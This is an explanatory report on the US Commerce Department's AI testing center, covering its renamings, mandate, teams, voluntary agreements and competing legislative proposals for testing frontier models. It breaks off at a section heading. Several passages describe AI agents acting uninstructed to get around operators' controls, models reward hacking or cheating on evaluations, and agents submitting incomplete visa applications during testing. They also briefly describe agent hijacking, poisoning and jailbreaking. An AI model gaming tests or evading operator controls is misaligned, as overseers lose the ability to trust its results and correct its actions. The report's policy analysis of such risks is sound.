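# The US Commerce Department's AI testing center and what a federal body would need to verify frontier models

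## The Commerce Department's AI testing center

The US Commerce Department has a small unit that tests advanced AI models, some of them before their public release. The unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded the unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

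The Commerce Department's AI testing center comes closer than any other federal office to being an examiner of AI companies. In July 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described it in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* as the main US government office for overseeing the most advanced models. The article also pointed out that nobody at the companies or elsewhere in government is legally required to listen to it. The center does not issue licenses or fines. It relies on its technical staff and whatever access developers agree to give it, and it operates under a mandate that the Trump administration rewrote in 2025.

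### Models, evaluations and claims

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. A model at the frontier last year may be ordinary today, which makes the term difficult to use in a rule. In July 2026, when the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing these models, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the questions still open. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it defined the term.

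An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Even a benchmark score depends on more than the model. Testers usually run the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and changing the harness can change the score. They also have to bring out the model's full ability with good prompts and enough computing power, which is called elicitation. Too little elicitation will make testers underestimate what the model can do.

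Verifying a developer's claim about a model takes more than a test score. Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. A tester could ask the model a few hundred chemistry questions and report the share it got right, but that score would cover only one version of the model, in one software setup, on one set of questions. To check the broader claim, the tester would want to confirm that the tested version is the one the public will get. The tester would also want to try the model with its safeguards (the refusal training and filters that stop dangerous help) switched off, to see what it knows, and then with them on while a skilled person tries to get past them. Someone would also have to judge whether the questions resemble the problems a weapon maker faces. If the developer adds that it ran its own tests before release, or that it watches closely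 for misuse, the tester would need to examine records and interview people, because questioning the model cannot confirm those claims.

Verification means independently checking whether a developer's claim about a model, its safeguards or its conduct is true. Evaluations supply part of the evidence. Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark, but verification depends on what the developer chooses, or is legally required, to show. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to taking high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The center mostly does evaluation today, and how much it can verify depends on how willing each developer is to cooperate.

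### The safety institute, 2023 to 2025

The center was founded soon after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order was published in the Federal Register two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and it covered much more than model testing. A summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and labor disruption alongside safety and security. In the 2023 order, the Biden White House called for "robust technical evaluations" in a passage about bias in hiring, housing and healthcare, so testing was meant to address unfair systems as well as dangerous ones.

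NIST also set up a consortium around the new institute, and the two are easy to confuse. The National (2026) reports that the consortium originated in a 2023 instruction from the Biden administration and launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. It brings companies and researchers together to discuss methods and guidelines. Testing a developer's unreleased model required a separate arrangement with that developer.

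The institute made its first such arrangements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The date comes from the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page with a machine-written summary, so it may be wrong. According to the same page, the institute and its British counterpart then carried out the first joint government evaluation of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test by the two institutes in its news items, which supports at least the outline of that account. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, when the developer can still change it or hold it back.

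For a while the government also had a compulsory tool. In January 2024 Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the government would use the act, a 1950 law that lets a president place demands on industry, to make AI companies tell it about their safety tests. This duty was separate from any agreement a company made with the institute, and it rested on an executive order that the next president was already promising to repeal. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National, called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation.

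### What changed in June 2025

President Trump repealed the order after taking office in January 2025 and issued his own, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute's future was unclear for several months. At the end of May, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the administration had chosen a name that kept the word "safety." According to an Axios source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the agency would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its international work.

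Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" from its name. In a department statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which limits he meant in the institute's case, since it had never had the power to regulate anyone.

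Lutnick gave the center six jobs:

- develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
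- look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system;
- coordinate testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and secure US dominance of international AI standards.

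Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the list does not mention discrimination, privacy or effects on jobs. Daily work probably changed less than those omissions suggest, because Biden's order was addressed to the whole government and the institute carried out only part of it. The center kept the voluntary agreements, capability testing and guidelines, and it remained within NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisers that June. The larger additions concern other countries. The center now had to examine Chinese and other foreign systems for hidden dangers. It also had to argue against foreign rules on American companies, even though its main work was testing those companies' products.

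Observers have mostly seen the center as a continuation of the institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." His group favors government testing and had reason to describe the announcement favorably. A year later, two sources familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Their account is better evidence than the announcement because it describes work the staff actually did.

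### "Demonstrable risks"

Under its 2025 mandate, the center is to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The department did not define "demonstrable." The word most naturally means that a tester can show the danger, for example by giving the model flawed software and seeing whether it finds the flaw and writes an attack. On that reading, the mandate gives lower priority to harms that show up only across a whole society, such as job losses, and to harms that nobody yet knows how to test for.

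NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes the center's work in the three fields. In cybersecurity, staff test whether models can discover vulnerabilities, develop exploits (working attacks on those vulnerabilities) and automate the other steps of an attack. In biology and chemistry, they test how well models predict and design biological molecules, and they interpret what the results mean for national security. Lutnick's list does not mention nuclear and radiological weapons, but the words "such as" leave room for them, and the center must coordinate with agencies including the Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear stockpile. The center leads only *unclassified* evaluations, so another agency must lead any test that depends on weapons secrets.

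In practice the staff have read the phrase broadly. In October 2026 they issued guidance on AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) that act uninstructed to get around their operators' controls. This subject falls outside biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity in the usual sense. The guidance came out of the AI Action Plan, the center's other source of instructions.

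### Seventeen tasks and a new name

The White House released the Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to the House Science Committee's hearing charter (2026), the plan grew out of Trump's January order and more than 10,000 public comments, and its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. By NIST's count, seventeen of the plan's tasks went to the center, which has a budget of about $10 million a year. The tasks cover measurement science, coordination among agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations and the analysis of global competition.

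The October guidance came from one of the seventeen tasks, which was to add AI to the government's existing doctrine for responding to incidents, so that the failure of an AI system would do as little damage as possible to critical services. The plan had NIST lead the task, with the center taking part, and work with the AI and cybersecurity industries. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" at a NIST workshop, as the subtitle of *AI Incident Management* puts it. Five months later the center published ten practices, written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. For instance, a developer should confirm that it has contained a misbehaving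 agent before letting agents resume work, and should notify the government. All ten practices are voluntary, and they were published about fifteen months after the plan.

By then the center had its third name. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to revise older documents, so the center's recent assessments still carry the name CAISI. On September 30, NIST updated the center's careers page and its own general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

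The order's definition of "superintelligence", quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. These are roughly machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans have set. The term can mislead because researchers use it for a hypothetical machine that outdoes humans at every kind of thinking. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The renaming did not change the center's mandate. The six jobs on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, except that the page changes "AI" to "SI" and drops two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

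### Six teams

The center has offices in Washington and San Francisco and divides its work among six small teams, whose members often help one another out.

The **Cyber** and **Chem/Bio** teams handle the dangers Lutnick named. The Cyber team runs some tests automatically and others with human experts working alongside the model. The expert tests matter because a real attacker would be a person using a model. The Chem/Bio team builds its own benchmarks to track both general-purpose models and specialized biological and chemical ones. Both teams have to explain what a result means for national security, which is often harder than producing the result. They also work with outside specialists on better ways of measuring.

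**Frontier Assessment** works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations, compares US and foreign systems, and briefs the rest of the government on where the technology is going. Much of its work is building infrastructure to run many tests quickly, since a developer may allow only a short time for testing before release. A pass-or-fail test gives a zero both to a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack and to one that fails at the first step, so the team is designing measures that distinguish them. Some of the work on foreign systems is public, and NIST records that the center has evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

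The **Agent Security** team attacks AI systems to learn how to defend them. NIST lists four problems the team studies. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Jailbreaking uses clever prompts to get a model past its safeguards. In reward hacking, the model itself finds a way to earn a high score without doing the intended task. Reward hacking can also make the center's own test results unreliable, and the center has published a research blog post about models that cheat on evaluations.

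**Applied Systems** studies AI in ordinary use. Its staff run field tests of what users prefer and "uplift studies" that measure how much more productive people become with AI help. They also check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure, whether scores predict performance outside the test, and whether the gap between two models could be due to chance. The center's report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026), is in this line of work. It draws on three 2025 workshops and a literature review, and it records repeated requests from practitioners for guidance on field studies and incident tracking.

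Finally, **Partnerships** manages the center's agreements with developers and universities, writes guidelines with industry, and works with other NIST staff on voluntary standards. The center also has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, it helps evaluate AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying.

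### What a voluntary agreement gives the center

An agreement with a developer lets the center test a model before the public can use it, report its findings to the developer, and conduct joint research. Without such access, officials would first get to use each new model on the same day as everyone else, including people who want to misuse it.

Everything else depends on the developer's consent. The center cannot require a company to share a model, provide a version without safeguards, or allow another two weeks of testing. It has no right to see internal records or question employees. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and the rest of the government, but they cannot order a change or delay a release. The Commerce Department has similar powers under its export controls, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found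 that the center, which had tested the model days earlier, played only a peripheral part in the decision.

The Associated Press compared the center's arrangement with AI companies to car safety, in a story that ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards, whereas AI companies began sharing details of their models with the center by agreement. Those agreements are hard to inspect. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer, which did not report that the agreements had ended.

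The center needs less permission to test some Chinese models than to test American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the center assessed in the summer of 2026, are both open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them without permission. The center's staff can test such models however they like and for as long as they like. Even this complete access is not enough for verification, because it does not show them how the developer trained the model or what its managers knew.

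### Where the center sits

Accounts of the center's place in government differ. NIST describes it as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director." *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News ran in November 2026, calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department" and reports that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to the White House as well. NIST's description is safer. Lutnick said in 2025 that the center would continue to operate within NIST, and the Associated Press story says the head of NIST is also the center's acting director, which leaves little room for formal independence.

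The center has no founding statute either. Its duties come from a secretary's announcement and a White House plan, so a new secretary or plan could change them. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was considering a bill that would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish such a center in NIST within 60 days of enactment. The bill would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

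## Two proposals for testing by government: a civilian center or the security agencies

People who want the government itself to test frontier models mostly favor one of two arrangements. Some would keep the work in a civilian office like the Commerce Department's center and give it more staff and a firm basis in law. Others would put security agencies in charge, chiefly the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. Both proposals advanced in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that lets the NSA's director decide which models need special handling because of their cyber abilities. On June 25, a House committee voted unanimously to write the civilian center into law.

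### The case for a civilian center

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, starts from the problem that policymakers lack information about AI. Companies keep much of what they know about their newest models secret because of competition, and what does become public tends to stay among experts. Policymakers get few briefings, and those are general and sanitized. Some questions go unanswered because nobody in government has the staff to work on them. IFP's examples include whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks contain flaws that an attacker could exploit, and how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, which matters for export controls.

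A company has little commercial reason to investigate such things for the government, so IFP wants the government to have its own specialists with the authority, access and skills to do it. Industry already does general capability tests well, and IFP would assign few of the center's staff to them. Most of the staff would build and run national security tests, which includes reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or merely tried every option. Even a small center could run the core tests for weapons and cyber dangers and look for backdoors in foreign models. A well-equipped one could test more models more often and help the intelligence agencies decide what to find out about AI projects abroad.

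IFP's main evidence is what happened when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Although officials had had more than a year of warning, the White House had to hurriedly assemble a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure, had no access to it. This is good evidence that the government was unprepared, but weaker evidence that a bigger center would have prepared it, since the center already existed and the officials who later blocked Mythos paid little attention to its tests.

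Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to formally authorize the center, which FedScoop noted it has not yet done. Even the AI Action Plan only recommends the center's tasks. Obernolte has long argued that federal AI standards would help keep the United States in the lead. At the committee's June meeting, he said the center had too many responsibilities for the funding then on offer, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would also give the center some protection against a hostile administration. Transformer added that stability might help it attract talent, which is plausible given that its director lost his job in April 2026 after four days.

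Some supporters of free markets agree. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), an article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute think tank, argues that the center "has the right focus but needs more capacity." A center that sticks to cyberattacks and weapons can show whether its tests work, and it gives companies less reason to fear that it will grow into a general regulator of their models' output.

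By August 2026, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Voluntary testing cannot happen without the support of the companies being tested. But a developer might also like the center because it provides expert feedback and has no power to order the developer to do anything. Obernolte's bill would not give the center that power.

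### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would do

The bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the committee's vote, would turn most of the center's present work into legal duties. The center would have to evaluate American models by voluntary agreement, assess models from foreign adversaries, study how to secure AI systems, and help NIST's laboratories with voluntary standards. It would also have to find out whether developers adopt those standards and, if not, what stops them.

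The center's 2025 mandate has it lead only unclassified evaluations, but the bill would allow "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate," of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The bill would also give the director a seat in every interagency White House process on AI policy and let the director send findings straight to the National Security Council. This access addresses the center's experience with Mythos fairly directly, although nobody would have to follow the center's advice.

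The center would also have 180 days to define "covered artificial intelligence system," the term that determines which systems its evaluations and agreements cover. It would have to identify the characteristics and capabilities that give a system implications for national or economic security, in coordination with the director of national intelligence, CISA and the White House science office.

The bill offers companies strong protection in return for cooperation. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and outsiders could not obtain that information through a freedom of information request. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer showed the center that its safeguards fail against a certain trick, the center could warn the White House, but a state regulator could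 not build a case on that information. The limit on regulatory use would probably lead companies to share more, but it would also make the center much less useful to any regulator that Congress might create later.

The section creating the center would expire five years after enactment, so the center may not be permanent. The section also explicitly denies the director regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations.

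Under the bill's June 22 text, the secretary of commerce "may" study moving the center out of NIST but does not have to, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The study would consider moving the center only to another agency within the Commerce Department or to a new agency of its own there, not to the Energy Department or the Pentagon. It would also include recommendations on how much authority and funding the center should have. The secretary would have to send the study to the House and Senate committees within 30 days of finishing it.

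### The bill after the midterm elections

The committee's vote remains the last action listed on the American Institute of Physics' bill-tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026). In November, voters gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

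Obernolte has said that House Republicans hope to pass their summer AI bill before that date, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He may not have meant H.R. 9363, because the funding Vedomosti describes matches the Great American AI Act, a much wider draft that Obernolte wrote with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, a provision that lost it the support of most Democrats.

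Obernolte and Trahan later put parts of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, a bill on reporting incidents and auditing developers. By November, Trahan was rewriting that bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. H.R. 9363, by contrast, does not override state AI laws, and members of both parties voted for it, so either party could reintroduce it in January with little rewriting. It is less clear whether the new majority would accept a center without powers.

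### Which department should house the center

The main objection to keeping a civilian center in the Commerce Department is that the department exists to help American business, so a tester there might hesitate to announce that a leading American model is dangerous. The department's stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists promoting exports from small and medium-sized businesses among its main functions. The center's own duty to argue against foreign rules on American companies adds to the conflict of interest.

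Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had therefore discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources, War has expertise in military use, and State has expertise in diplomacy. The Great American AI Act would have moved the center out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, and given it the added job of licensing private auditors. The move would have done little to address the objection, because Commerce's mission would have stayed the same.

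Supporters of keeping the center in the Commerce Department can reply that a center without legal powers depends on developers' trust. Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made this point in a June 2026 letter to two White House officials, crediting NIST's experts with having become "a trusted resource" for developers by working with them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A developer might be slower to hand an unreleased model to a spy agency.

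The Commerce Department has also shown that it can act against large AI companies, because it formally blocked Mythos and Fable. The pressure to reopen access came from outside the department, mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, and no other department would have protected the center from them. The other departments that could house the center have their own interests, too. Transformer counts the Energy Department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies as an advantage, but the agreement also makes the department their business partner.

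The conflict of missions is therefore a stronger reason to give the center clear rules on its findings than to move it. The conflict would become more serious if Congress also let the Commerce Department decide whether a model may be released. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

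Other members of the next Congress favor different agencies. Sen. Mark Warner's framework would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models, while Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency. Rep. Ted Lieu's bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials.

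### What only the security agencies can test

The case for the security agencies is that an examiner has to know the right answer to grade a model's answer. Suppose a tester asks a model how to fix a problem in the design of a nuclear weapon. A civilian chemist or programmer could not tell whether the reply would help a weapon maker or waste his time, because judging it requires knowing how working weapons solve the problem. In the United States, the people who know this mostly work at the Energy Department's laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and the law restricts what they know to people with the proper clearance. Even the list of questions may be secret, because it shows which problems are hard.

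The NSA has a comparable advantage in cyber testing. Public tests often use published software flaws, which may have appeared in a model's training data. An agency that knows of unpublished flaws can test whether a model finds them by itself. The NSA also knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and can judge whether a model would give them anything they lack. Budd, who wanted the center to continue its work, called the NSA's cyber expertise "world-class."

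Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, makes a similar argument against leaving the job to outside testing organizations. He said in November that they can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The clearance argument applies to some of the civilian center's work, but not to most of it. A tester doesn't need classified information to find out whether a model will write malicious code for a stranger, or whether hidden text in an email can hijack an agent.

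### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House used this approach in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section on frontier models puts the departments of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge. They must consult the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, and several White House officials. The order does not name the center.

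The three departments had 60 days for two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes that determination. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA, but need not consult NIST. The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The order does not name a role for the Energy Department.

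The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

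The 30 days are a maximum. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order also states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. In this respect the security agencies got no more power over developers than the center has, but they did get the lead within government and the right to set a threshold using tests that outsiders cannot see.

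Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defense. It has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse, again with voluntary help from industry, to find software vulnerabilities and get patches to the organizations that need them. This focus helps explain the order's choice of agencies, because a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to whoever gets it first. However, Transformer reported in July that the center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for models that the White House was then preparing.

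### A testing program at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would go further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation program for advanced AI in the Energy Department. The program would offer classified testing, and its testers would try to break a model's safeguards with the methods a hostile state would use. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part, and any that released such a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

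The Energy Department is a sensible choice if nuclear and other weapons are the main worry, since it already has cleared scientists, secure buildings and some of the world's largest computers. It is a less obvious choice for cyberattacks, which the NSA knows more about, or for the behavior of commercial AI agents, which the center has studied. The choice of department is also separate from whether testing is mandatory. Congress could require testing and leave it at NIST, or keep it voluntary and move it to Los Alamos. People who support the bill for its penalties may not have a strong view on which department does the testing.

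### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, giving its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, a leading role in AI policy. The three vice chairs, according to the Hindustan Times, are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

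The Force coordinates agencies but does not test models. It has 120 days to report to the president, with the deadline falling in the first half of February 2027. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study risks. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists the study's three areas: cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure; biological dangers and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and how to keep models under control and hold someone responsible for them.

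Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the Force also set up committees on incident reporting and response, on protecting infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability. Clayton appears most interested in the first. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat." He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The Force is considering whether to make reports of such incidents mandatory. These reports would give the government information that no benchmark can provide, because they would cover what a model did outside the test.

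Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. The charge of mixed motives applies here as much as to Commerce. Trump tasked the Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, leads the council writing the risk study, and Transformer associates him with the more industry-friendly side of the dispute over Mythos.

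### Secrecy, consumers and civil rights

Most of the people who have to decide whether to trust a model cannot see the results of classified tests. A hospital choosing an AI system for its records office cannot read the NSA's benchmark results, and neither can a university researcher who might notice a mistake in the method. Budd made this case in his letter to the White House after reports that the center had to stop publishing its findings. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the center's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, and it may let the director decide only which models pass the threshold.

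The other part of the objection is that some harms fall outside the security agencies' expertise and mission. A model that rates job applicants lower because of their names harms them, but the bias is of no use to a foreign army. A weapons laboratory has no particular skill in finding it, and an intelligence agency has little reason to look for it.

Defenders of the security agencies have a good answer to objections about secrecy, at least for the most dangerous subjects. A detailed report on how a model helped someone make a nerve agent would help others make one. The June order also allows the agencies to share their assessments "as appropriate" with developers and researchers, who are best placed to fix a flaw.

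They can point to the Force on consumers and civil rights. Its report must cover civil liberties, one of its vice chairs runs the main federal consumer protection agency, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers and public interest groups among those the Force will consult. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also counts a serious erosion of civil liberties among the incidents its program would look for. These answers are weaker, because consulting consumer groups does not amount to testing a model for bias, and none of the three areas in the risk study is about consumers or discrimination.

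The civilian center has much the same gap, however. Lutnick's 2025 mandate for it does not mention discrimination or privacy, and H.R. 9363 would have it evaluate threats to national and economic security. Moving the tests to the NSA would therefore take little consumer or civil rights work away from the center. A civilian office could take on such work more easily if Congress assigned it, but so far the main bill to establish the center does not include it.

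### How the two could work together

Very few supporters of either proposal want to exclude the agencies favored by the other. IFP expects the center to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Energy and Homeland Security Departments, which would reduce the staff it needs. H.R. 9363 would require the director to consult the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security and the intelligence agencies. Budd asked the White House to let the NSA and the center work together, and to publish the center's research where possible.

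Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA do the reviews. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give real authority to the agency with the clearances, but Commerce would mainly write rules, even though its strength in AI is a staff that knows how to test.

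Dividing the tests by whether they require secret knowledge would make better use of both the center and the security agencies. The center could receive the model, build the test harness, run the unclassified tests and publish a summary. Cleared staff at the NSA and the laboratories would then run the tests that depend on secrets. Developers would deal with one office instead of several. The center would need some cleared staff of its own to understand those results, and the bill's permission for classified evaluations would help.

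It is harder to settle who decides when the testers disagree. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides and does not have to ask NIST. Under H.R. 9363, the center's director could take an objection to the National Security Council but could not overrule anyone. The two documents would also produce separate lists of models, the NSA's "covered frontier models" and the center's "covered artificial intelligence systems." The NSA's list depends only on cyber ability, while the center's would depend on any capability that matters for national or economic security. A model with dangerous skill in biology could easily be on the center's list but not the NSA's, so a joint program would need a single definition before it could tell developers which models to submit.

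## Two proposals for testing outside government: licensed auditors or the developers themselves

Some people propose that private organizations do most of the testing. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, the government would license auditors to examine frontier developers and would then check the auditors' work. Others would let developers test their own models, make public commitments about safety and choose their own outside reviewers. The White House moved toward this approach in September 2026, when leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord.

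### Why license private auditors

Trahan's main argument for private auditors is speed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technologies as the developers. A benchmark that identifies dangerous models this year may be too easy next year, and Congress cannot rewrite a statute each time. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach to lawmakers, wants Congress to set the goal and let competing auditors improve the methods. The government would revoke the license of any auditor whose work failed in practice. The federal government has never licensed an auditor of this kind, so it is still a prediction that they would be more agile.

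Licensing would also address a weakness in the center's agreements, under which developers decide what testers may see. A licensed auditor would have a legal right to examine a company's records and talk to its staff.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that companies would not need government approval before deploying a model. A slow audit would therefore not delay a release, but a dangerous model could reach the public before an auditor had looked at it.

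### How an audit would work

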